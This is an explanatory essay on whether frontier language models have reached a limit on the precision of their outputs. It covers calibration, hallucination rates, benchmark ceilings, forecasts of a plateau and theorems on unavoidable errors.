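# Have frontier language models reached a ceiling on the precision of their outputs?

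## What would a ceiling on output precision mean?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Frontier models are the most capable of these programs at a given time. Output precision, in the broad sense, is how exactly and dependably a model's output matches what is correct or what the user asked for. It matters when people use the models to look up facts, write software and prove theorems. Some observers think output precision is already near the highest level language models can reach. Others say recent gains in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity show no such limit.

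The two camps can both be right, about different things. "Precision" may stand for at least five quantities and "ceiling" for at least three kinds of limit, and a model can stand still on one quantity while it improves on another. (Numerical precision, the number of bits the hardware spends on each number inside the model, is a separate matter.)

### How a model produces an answer

Given a prompt, a language model computes each token's probability of coming next, for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that begins "I wrote a", after which "letter" and "book" should get high probabilities and "waffle" a low one. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again,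 repeating until the answer is complete.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. At 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales, so a token twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and all the tokens before it.

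Nothing in this loop checks whether the text is true. Any correctness has to come from the probabilities, and so from training.

Most of that work happens during pretraining. The model processes a very large body of text, and at each position the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to give the actual next token a higher probability. Developers track progress by the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text on average. This loss cannot reach zero because text is never fully predictable. Pretraining gives a model grammar, facts and some skill at any task that appears often in the text. It also biases the model towards likely wording. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable, although the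 rule was the same. GPT-4 is an old model, and they tested it without step-by-step reasoning.

In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's outputs and train it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and code, an automatic check of the result. Step-by-step reasoning adds computation at the time of use. The model writes out intermediate steps, then predicts the final answer from text that includes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. So a limit on what pretraining alone can achieve would not necessarily limit the finished system.

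### One hundred questions

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports how often two of the company's models did each on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the others by division.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Answer precision | Hallucination rate |
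|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46% | 33% |

Accuracy, the share of all 100 questions that a model gets right, is slightly lower for the newer model. Answer precision, the share of the answers given that are right, nearly doubled, from 24 of 99 for the older model to 22 of 48 for the newer one. The hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, fell by two thirds. Anyone who followed accuracy alone would have reported a plateau. The drawback is that the newer model left more than half of the questions unanswered.

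Precision can also mean giving the same answer when the same question is repeated. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post of the same title, describes a test in which an open-source model was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Random sampling explains only part of such variation. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis that attributes most of the rest to changes in server load, which alter the size of the batches in which a provider processes many users' requests.

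*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 succeeded or failed at the same task. Each model worked as an agent, using tools, and attempted every task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score doesn't depend on whether the model is right. Consistency was low across all the models, and small models often matched or beat large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of tackling a task.

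*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70 out of 100 right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The confidence may be a number the model writes down or may come from its output probabilities, and the two can disagree.

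*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers to the same question, grouped them by meaning, and took the frequency of the most common one as the model's confidence. By this measure, models fresh from pretraining were well calibrated. The proposed reason is that a model that is 70% confident but only 60% right could lower its loss by shifting some probability elsewhere, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both broke this calibration. Yet when *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to state a probability, more reasoning helped. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort and about 0.12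 at the two higher settings. The two results are compatible because answer frequencies and stated probabilities are different signals. The Brier score also rewards being right more often, so some or all of the gain may come from accuracy rather than calibration.

A model can solve very hard problems and still be badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. Its estimates averaged 62% on the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, but it settled only nine (10%), with computer-checked proofs. The design exaggerates this gap somewhat, because the model listed only problems it gave itself at least even odds of settling, which selects for overestimates. The model was better at ranking the problems than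 at estimating its chances, and a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

The last sense of precision concerns long outputs in which every part must be right. Treat the 100 answers as a single form that is worthless if it contains one mistake. A model that gets each answer right 99% of the time, independently, completes a flawless form only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per answer the figure is 90%. A gain too small to notice on the question-by-question score can decide whether the long output is usable. (Real errors need not be independent, and a model may catch some of its own.)

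### Ceilings of the test, the task and the model

A test score cannot exceed 100%, and the practical limit is usually lower because some of the official answers are wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that dataset's inherent error at about 3%, so a model with perfect knowledge should score about 97%. Other tests have much higher error rates. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy markedly for all the models. It also made them look better calibrated, because confident correct answers were no longer counted as confident mistakes.

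Other limits lie in the task itself. Some requests have no single right answer, and some have one that nobody could work out from the information given. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test of the second kind with a limit that can be calculated. The model is told a person's sex and an age the person reached, and must guess the age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American actuarial tables give the chance that any guess is right, and the best possible guesses would score 56.8% on average. Five reasoning models from 2025 averaged 54.2%, only 2.6 points below that limit. There was more room to improve calibration. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, scored 53% but reported 80% confidence, while the reasoning models' average confidence was within a point of their average score.

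Task ceilings are easy to misjudge, though. ConfidenceBench includes 50 multiple-choice questions that its designers considered unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options would get about a quarter of them right, but the stronger models did far better while reporting 25% confidence.

The third kind of ceiling is a limit set by the model's own design, size or training. Memory for facts is the clearest case. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits. At those rates, a model with a billion parameters could store at most 400 million such years, and nothing else. Li put about 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to open-weight models,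 whose parameter counts are public, and found that the share answered correctly rises linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Li found no statistically detectable improvement in newer models over older ones of the same size.

This ceiling is real, but it applies to a model of a given size answering from memory, and a larger model has a higher one. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error in such recall: facts the model never stored and facts it stored too coarsely. A system that can search for the answer may avoid both. The claim that language models in general are near their endpoint requires much stronger evidence of a limit that would also apply to the next model, with more parameters, different training and better tools. Neither a saturated benchmark nor an unanswerable question is evidence of such a limit.

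### Why scores flatten

Any score with a maximum has to flatten as it gets close, even if the model is improving steadily. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions with even odds of getting each one right, and every new generation multiplies those odds by four. The scores run 50, 80, 94, 98.5 and 99.6. The gains shrink from 30 points to about one, which on a chart looks as if progress is stalling. But the number of wrong answers falls from 50 to 20, 6, 1.5 and 0.4, and by the end each generation removes about three quarters of those that remain.

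*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) fitted a curve of this kind to real models that were asked for scholarly references on 24 topics. The quality of recall followed an S-shape, rising from a floor to a ceiling as model size and the topic's frequency in the training data grew. On such a curve, the benefit of a given increase in size is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the current quality, so the benefit at 95% is about a fifth of the benefit at 50%. The fit is fairly loose, with the two factors explaining 60% of the variation across 16 models, and the researchers chose the S-shape partly because the score is bounded. But the flattening follows mathematically from the score having a maximum and does not depend on their data.

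The difficulty of the problems a model can solve has no such built-in maximum. When a set of 100 questions becomes too easy, someone can write a harder set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematics problems that need novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By September 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had settled the nine conjectures in the study by Khaitan and colleagues. How much insight those nine required is debatable, but they were open problems, and scores on a school mathematics test would not have shown this progress. The difficulty of the problems models can solve could also stop rising. That would be a discovery about the models, whereas a percentage score should be expected to level off just below 100.

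### A floor above zero and a floor already reached

On many tasks, errors can never reach zero. It does not follow that today's models have reached the lowest error rate possible, though the debate often moves from the first claim to the second. o4-mini gave 75 wrong answers in 100 and its successor gave 26. If the lowest attainable number were three, zero would have been out of reach for both models, but both could still have improved.

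*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some possible standards of correctness, every language model fails on infinitely many inputs. It also proves that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of meeting such an input can be made as small as one likes. These results are compatible because infinitely many inputs can still be very rare in use. For example, a model that failed only on prompts longer than a billion characters would fail on infinitely many prompts, but no user would encounter the failures.

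Whether a ceiling exists also depends on which errors are counted. OpenAI says in one post that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no determinable answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both claims are true, since an abstention counts as a missed question but not as a wrong answer. A model could therefore avoid all wrong answers by declining every question, so a claim about a minimum error rate is useful only if it states how many questions the model must answer.

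LifeEval is unusual because actuarial tables fix the limit on accuracy in advance, which shows that accuracy on it can barely improve. For most tasks people give a model, no such table exists, and people disagree about where the limit is.

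## Who says the endpoint is near, and on what grounds?

No well-known researcher or critic seems to have written that language models are near the "logical endpoint" of output precision. The closest claims are narrower, for example that one training method has reached its limits or that most users no longer notice when a model improves.

Andrikopoulos (2026), an independent researcher in London, comes closest to saying outright that the endpoint is near. In *Grouping the Stochastic Machine*, he writes that frontier models "have saturated accuracy" and are "smart enough". He means on well-specified engineering tasks, and he thinks models still differ in how consistently they repeat a result. His own test fits the accuracy claim badly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 attempted six programming tasks five times each. It passed five tasks every time and failed the sixth every time, always through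 the same mistake. The model was therefore perfectly consistent and fell short only on accuracy, which he considers saturated. With one written rule added to its instructions, it passed the sixth task in all five attempts.

### The argument in four steps

In its fullest form, the endpoint argument would run like this:

1. A language model imitates text statistically.
2. Imitation has a best possible level.
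3. The latest models are close to that level.
4. What remains is to make them cheaper and package them better.

The first step is a fair description of pretraining. The second is true in the sense that no predictor can do better than the real probabilities of the text. But a perfect predictor might still be far better than any existing model, so the argument needs the stronger claim that a model trained on human writing can't outdo the people who wrote it. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, mentions a counterexample from chess, where language models trained on records of games by weak players played better than anyone in those records. A likely reason is that players make different mistakes, so the most probable move is often better than the one a given player would choose.

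Reinforcement learning is a problem for the first step. A developer who rewards a model for writing code that passes tests is no longer training it only to write what people tend to write. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* cites reinforcement learning against critics who call language models glorified autocomplete. So anyone who thinks the endpoint is near must also think that reinforcement learning adds little, or that its gains will soon run out too.

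### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had predicted disappointment for years, called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He claims that models are stuck with a great deal still to fix, which is almost the opposite of saying that they have little left to improve. Marcus accepts that models imitate, and wrote in 2023 that they work on "fossilized" outputs of human language, but he thinks the results are far from perfect. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, he complains that models fail at larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and that OpenAI's o3 hallucinates more than attentive people do. He would rather see a different kind of AI than better packaging for this one.

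The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport asked whether current AI might be about as good as it would get "for a while". His argument in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* is based on the history of training. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were big advances because OpenAI pretrained larger models on more text. After GPT-4 the same approach brought smaller gains, so from about autumn 2024 companies concentrated on training that refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport concluded that products would improve only in small steps.

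That is close to the third and fourth steps of the argument, but it adds a time limit and includes no theory of how good imitation can get. Some of his evidence has little to do with precision. For instance, more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back the older GPT-4o, but their preference doesn't show which model was right more often. Marcus also told him that few companies found 2025 models much more useful than 2024 models, which is more relevant but is an impression rather than a measurement.

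The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have since shared internal measurements that bear on the car comparison. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Newport was right that companies had found gains outside pretraining, but he seems to have underrated how large those gains could be.

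### A forecast of diminishing returns

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, March 2025) gives the most detailed prediction. Ruthenis expected progress to continue but to have less and less to do with models becoming generally smarter, though he declined to say that pretraining would plateau. He expected GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 each to bring small conveniences and higher benchmark scores, but no fundamental change. Reinforcement learning would make models reliable on some fixed tasks, but it wouldn't carry over much to areas where answers are hard to check.

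His reason is a version of the imitation premise. He thinks a model can solve the problems whose solutions are in its training data, along with close variants of them, and that people overestimate its range because they don't know what that data contains. One participant in the discussion below the essay came closer to claiming that the endpoint is near, writing that the method had used up most of its potential for general reasoning by GPT-3.5 and was now "asymptoting out around something", meaning that it was approaching a limit.

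Ruthenis also doubted that much longer step-by-step reasoning would lead to mathematics being solved, but said that if it did, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold.

### The end of scaling

Two Princeton computer scientists argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in 2024 that developers might already be at the limit of high-quality training data. They saw virtually no chance that scaling, which means building models with ever more computing power and data, would alone lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

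The AI researcher Sara Hooker makes a related case in her essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026) summarises it, but Claude wrote that article, so it is weak evidence of her exact position. The article gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that outscored Falcon 180B, a leading open model from the year before, with about one twenty-second as many parameters. This counts against the idea that bigger is always better, but also against the endpoint argument, because better training produced better results from a much smaller model. The gain may not extend to every kind of output, since Li found no such improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size can recall.

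Hooker also sat on the 12-member panel behind the latest report of AI100, a Stanford study that assesses the state of AI every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports the panel's view that new high-quality data is running short and that computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, but it doesn't infer from this that outputs will stop improving. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main points, the last of which is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

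### Good enough for most users

A milder version doesn't rely on the imitation premise. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, asks whether language models will follow the same path as passenger aircraft. Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its main project, a supersonic airliner. About 60 years later, airliners still largely resemble the 747, and supersonic travel never became common because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the cost and noise. Better language models might likewise be possible but not worth building.

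The analogy holds only if the better product stays expensive. Supersonic flight did, but the Llama example suggests that a far smaller language model can soon match a larger one's performance, and smaller models are normally cheaper to run. A better comparison might be a market in which luxury features become standard within a year.

*AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, an August 2026 column in Business Standard, argues that a model can become much more powerful while most people's experience barely changes. It cites, among other evidence, a PricewaterhouseCoopers workforce survey in which 14% of respondents used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. The column also accepts that AI has begun to solve problems that had defeated leading mathematicians.

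Those survey figures measure how often people use AI, not how often it is right. Users can also easily miss a gain in precision. Of the two OpenAI models compared earlier, the newer one gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA. But someone who never checks the answers might notice only that it answers "I don't know" more often, and conclude that it had got worse.

### Carlini's reply

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, believes a fundamental obstacle will eventually stop language models from improving exponentially, but he admits he has no idea what it will be. He objects to people who claim to know where that obstacle lies.

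Carlini compares the problem to reaching the moon by building towers. Each taller tower gets closer, but physics explains why none will ever get there. No known law sets a similar limit on language models. Critics instead name things they think models won't do, and models have since done several of them. For example, critics argued that a model could never solve a problem that needs many steps, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. Step-by-step reasoning got round this by letting a model write thousands of tokens before it answers. Carlini therefore asks sceptics to say in advance what a model would have to do to change their minds. Ruthenis had partly done so with his remark about mathematics.

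Carlini wrote this a week before he joined Anthropic, which gave him a stake in the matter. He thought it possible that models would surpass human experts at most economically useful intellectual work within three to five years, but he also thought a five-year plateau possible.

He uses the American space programme to show how a plateau might come about. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. It then fell by half within five years, and the moon landings ended in 1972, though anyone extrapolating from the earlier growth might have expected people on Mars before long. Progress in language models could stop in the same way if investors lost patience. That plateau would be well below any technical ceiling, so it would not show how precise the outputs could have become.

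### What the plateau claims predicted

According to News Anyway, the press reported in late 2024 that an OpenAI model known as Orion had fallen short of the company's expectations, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Carlini recalls people saying at the time that nothing better than GPT-4 would appear. Within months OpenAI had presented o1 and o3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released r1, all of them trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Carlini notes that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. The gains from larger pretraining runs had indeed slowed, and the sceptics' mistake was to assume that the same was true of progress as a whole.

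*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (May 2025) concluded that progress in reasoning had stopped over a nine-month period. It attributed almost all the improvement since GPT-4 to hidden instructions or to training that made models reason step by step. Four months later, McGinness and Baumgartner's *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) compared leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on true-or-false logic questions. It found a significant improvement between 2024 and 2025, which it credited to models trained to think before answering. The stall may have appeared only because of the nine months the earlier paper covered. The gains since GPT-4 are also real even if they came from step-by-step reasoning.

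The best-known measure of progress, the time horizon, kept rising after GPT-5. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the programming tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released six months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, but even 5 hours is above the central estimate for GPT-5.

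However, programming tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check are an easy setting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI at work. The tasks that models could handle there were far shorter than such benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that progress fell short of those forecasts, but he doesn't say it has stopped.

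Ruthenis's forecast has a mixed record. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, but the best score was then about 40%. He was much too cautious about mathematics beyond the benchmarks. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. It is debatable whether this means mathematics is "solved", but it comes close to the condition under which he said his other predictions might fail. These results don't test his prediction about areas where answers are hard to check.

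### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares a wider set of forecasts with what happened. He includes his own predictions, which were more optimistic than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
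| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

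Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. If the September 2026 result holds up, AI did so less than two years after the survey. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, predicted it in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

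Some forecasts of slow change were right. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that the median forecast for that year was fairly good. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. Their only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Predicting one year ahead was evidently easier than predicting two, but the notable errors were again underestimates.

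Todd's results are less independent than they look in a table, because the same few models account for most of them. More importantly for output precision, none of the forecasts in the table concerns hallucination or the share of a model's answers that are correct. They show that people underestimated what models could do, mainly in mathematics and programming. A forecaster could have badly underestimated those abilities and still been right that factual answers would hardly become more reliable.

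Past failed predictions of a plateau weaken one common kind of evidence for a plateau, the disappointing new model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a plateau has begun, and that a real plateau would produce a disappointing flagship model 90% of the time. If flagship models disappointed only 10% of the time without a plateau, seeing one disappoint would raise the chance of a plateau to 50%. If they disappointed 60% of the time anyway, it would raise the chance to only 14%. These numbers are invented, but the second case looks more realistic because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both disappointed people and large gains followed each time.

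Even in the second case, the disappointment makes a plateau slightly more likely. The earlier false alarms make such disappointment weaker evidence of a plateau, but they don't show that growth will continue. If improvement does end one day, the correct prediction will come after many wrong ones. That record would count much less against a claim based on a proven or measured limit, such as the one the actuarial tables set for LifeEval.

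## Do theorems show that errors cannot be removed?

Several papers offer proofs that language models will always make errors. The proofs come from different branches of mathematics and concern different kinds of error, so a system to which one proof doesn't apply may still be subject to another. Most establish that a limit exists but don't show whether today's models are near it.

### An error for every model

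The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper sets aside the hard problem of what makes a sentence true and assumes a simplified world in which every possible input has exactly one correct output, fixed by a rule *f*, the ground truth. It defines a language model as any computer program that always finishes and returns an output. In this setting, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f*'s on at least one input.

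The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. List all the models in some large class, giving each stage of a model's training its own place on the list.
2. List all possible inputs.
3. Run the first model on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on, and note each output.
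4. Define the correct answer to each input as something other than the output just noted.

Suppose the first model answers "red" to the first question, the second answers "7" to the second, and the third answers "yes" to the third. The correct answers could be "blue", "8" and "no", and so on down the list, so that every model on the list is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to question *i* instead differs from the answers of all the first *i* models, every model is wrong infinitely often. The fifth model, for example, fails on question 5 and on every question after it.

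The argument also works for a list of one model. A model combined with a checking routine is another program, so no model can remove all its own errors by checking its work.

The proof, though, starts with a list of models and then constructs a world in which they are wrong. It gives no reason to think that the real world is like that. The ground truth in the constructed world is computable, so some program outside the list would answer every question correctly. The theorem shows that no single program would be right in every possible world.

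The definition of hallucination is also very demanding. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* points out that by this standard a pocket calculator hallucinates too, as does a person who can't factorise a fifteen-digit number. Xu and colleagues accept some limits themselves. Their theorem covers models that learn the ground truth only from examples of inputs and outputs, and they write that it doesn't apply to a model that gets information in other ways, such as from a database. They also say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. (Their formal definition is stricter than that remark, since it counts "I don't know" as an error whenever *f* gives a different answer.)

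### Infinitely many errors, rarely met

Suzuki and colleagues replied that even infinitely many errors can be made as rare as one likes. They prove this with a deliberately crude program called Rote Memorizer. It stores every question and answer in its training data, returns the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns nothing. Very long questions are rare, so with enough data the program will have stored nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask.

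The guarantee holds only if every answer in the training data is acceptable and the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions people later ask. In the worst case, it also needs an impractical amount of data, with enough examples to cover nearly all strings of the usual length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Provably, no method could manage with much less data unless it assumed something about the structure of language.

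Real language has a lot of structure, which is why real models can answer questions nobody has asked before. So the reply shows only that a model's frequent errors must come from its data or its algorithms, because the diagonal argument is compatible with an error rate of almost zero. It doesn't show that errors will become negligible in practice.

### Questions that no program can settle

The diagonal argument requires an invented ground truth, but there are also real problems that no program can fully solve. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

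*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that any model forced to answer yes or no when asked whether a program halts must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could put the corrections in a table. The model and the table together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The paper also gives a counting argument. Only about 2^*c* models can be described in *c* bits, and there are far more possible ground truths than that, so most ground truths fit no model of that size. But most possible ground truths are random tables of answers with no pattern to learn, unlike grammar or physics. The paper also claims limits in four other areas: long inputs, reasoning, retrieval of documents, and combining text with images. It is broader than the other papers but less careful. For example, it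 tries to prove that every model on a list fails infinitely often. At question *k*, the proof contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the proof contradicts each model only once. The result still holds, because Xu and colleagues give a valid proof of it.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how much a model can answer without ever being wrong if it may abstain. In a formal system of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can answer yes to all the provable statements and no to all the disprovable ones, even if it may abstain on the rest.

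A program allowed to run forever could search for a proof and a disproof of a statement side by side and stop when it found either, but there is no general rule for when it should give up. In simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition alone, an algorithm can settle every statement, although Xu and colleagues point out that its running time can grow doubly exponentially.

Imamura's result is about deciding arbitrary statements of arithmetic, which few people ask a chatbot to do. It holds for any computer program, not just language models, and Imamura states that it doesn't estimate how often real systems are wrong.

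### Facts that appear only once

Most people who worry about hallucination are thinking of more ordinary questions, such as someone's date of birth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* derives a minimum error rate for such facts that holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

The proof compares writing a valid text with recognising one. Any language model can serve as a classifier: accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and reject it otherwise. The threshold here is one divided by the number of possible erroneous texts. Now test the classifier on a mixture that is half valid texts from the training distribution and half random errors. The theorem states that

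error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

The error rate is the chance that a text written by the model is wrong. *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. *δ* measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's own text above it. *δ* is usually small after pretraining, which tends to leave models well calibrated.

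The bound holds because each kind of misclassification implies errors in the text the model generates. If the classifier accepts an erroneous text, the model must be assigning that text a sizeable probability and will sometimes produce it. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model assigns that text too little probability, and most of the missing probability has to go to errors.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates probability 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the mixture. *V*/*E* is 1/364 and *δ* is zero, so the minimum error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

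To turn this into a prediction, you need to estimate how often questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. Turing's method is to use the share of examples that occur exactly once. If you remove a random example from the data, the chance that it appears nowhere else is exactly that share, so the share is a good guess at the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of the birthday examples in the training data appear only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source should concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A pretrained model should get at least roughly that many wrong. The exact theorem lowers this bound by some corrections, which come to about one percentage point with a billion examples, and by *δ*.

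In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that regularities such as grammar, by contrast, recur throughout the data. The theory predicts no unavoidable errors on them.

The bound applies to a calibrated base model, meaning one that has had no training after pretraining. The OpenAI paper has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". As a counterexample for other systems, the paper describes a program that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program never hallucinates. Its *δ* is large, but a finished product does not have to keep *δ* small.

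The definition of a fact also matters. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the 2024 framework of Kalai and Vempala, from which this work grew, a fact is any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The OpenAI paper avoids this problem by letting any set of texts count as errors.

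Limited memory can also produce false statements, even with perfect data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, compare a model's memory for patternless facts to a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set that sometimes reports an item as present when it isn't. They prove that the best use of limited memory is to give high confidence to some false claims rather than abstain or forget. In such a filter, halving the share of absent items reported as present takes about one extra bit per stored item. So this limit, like the storage limit described earlier, depends on the size of the model.

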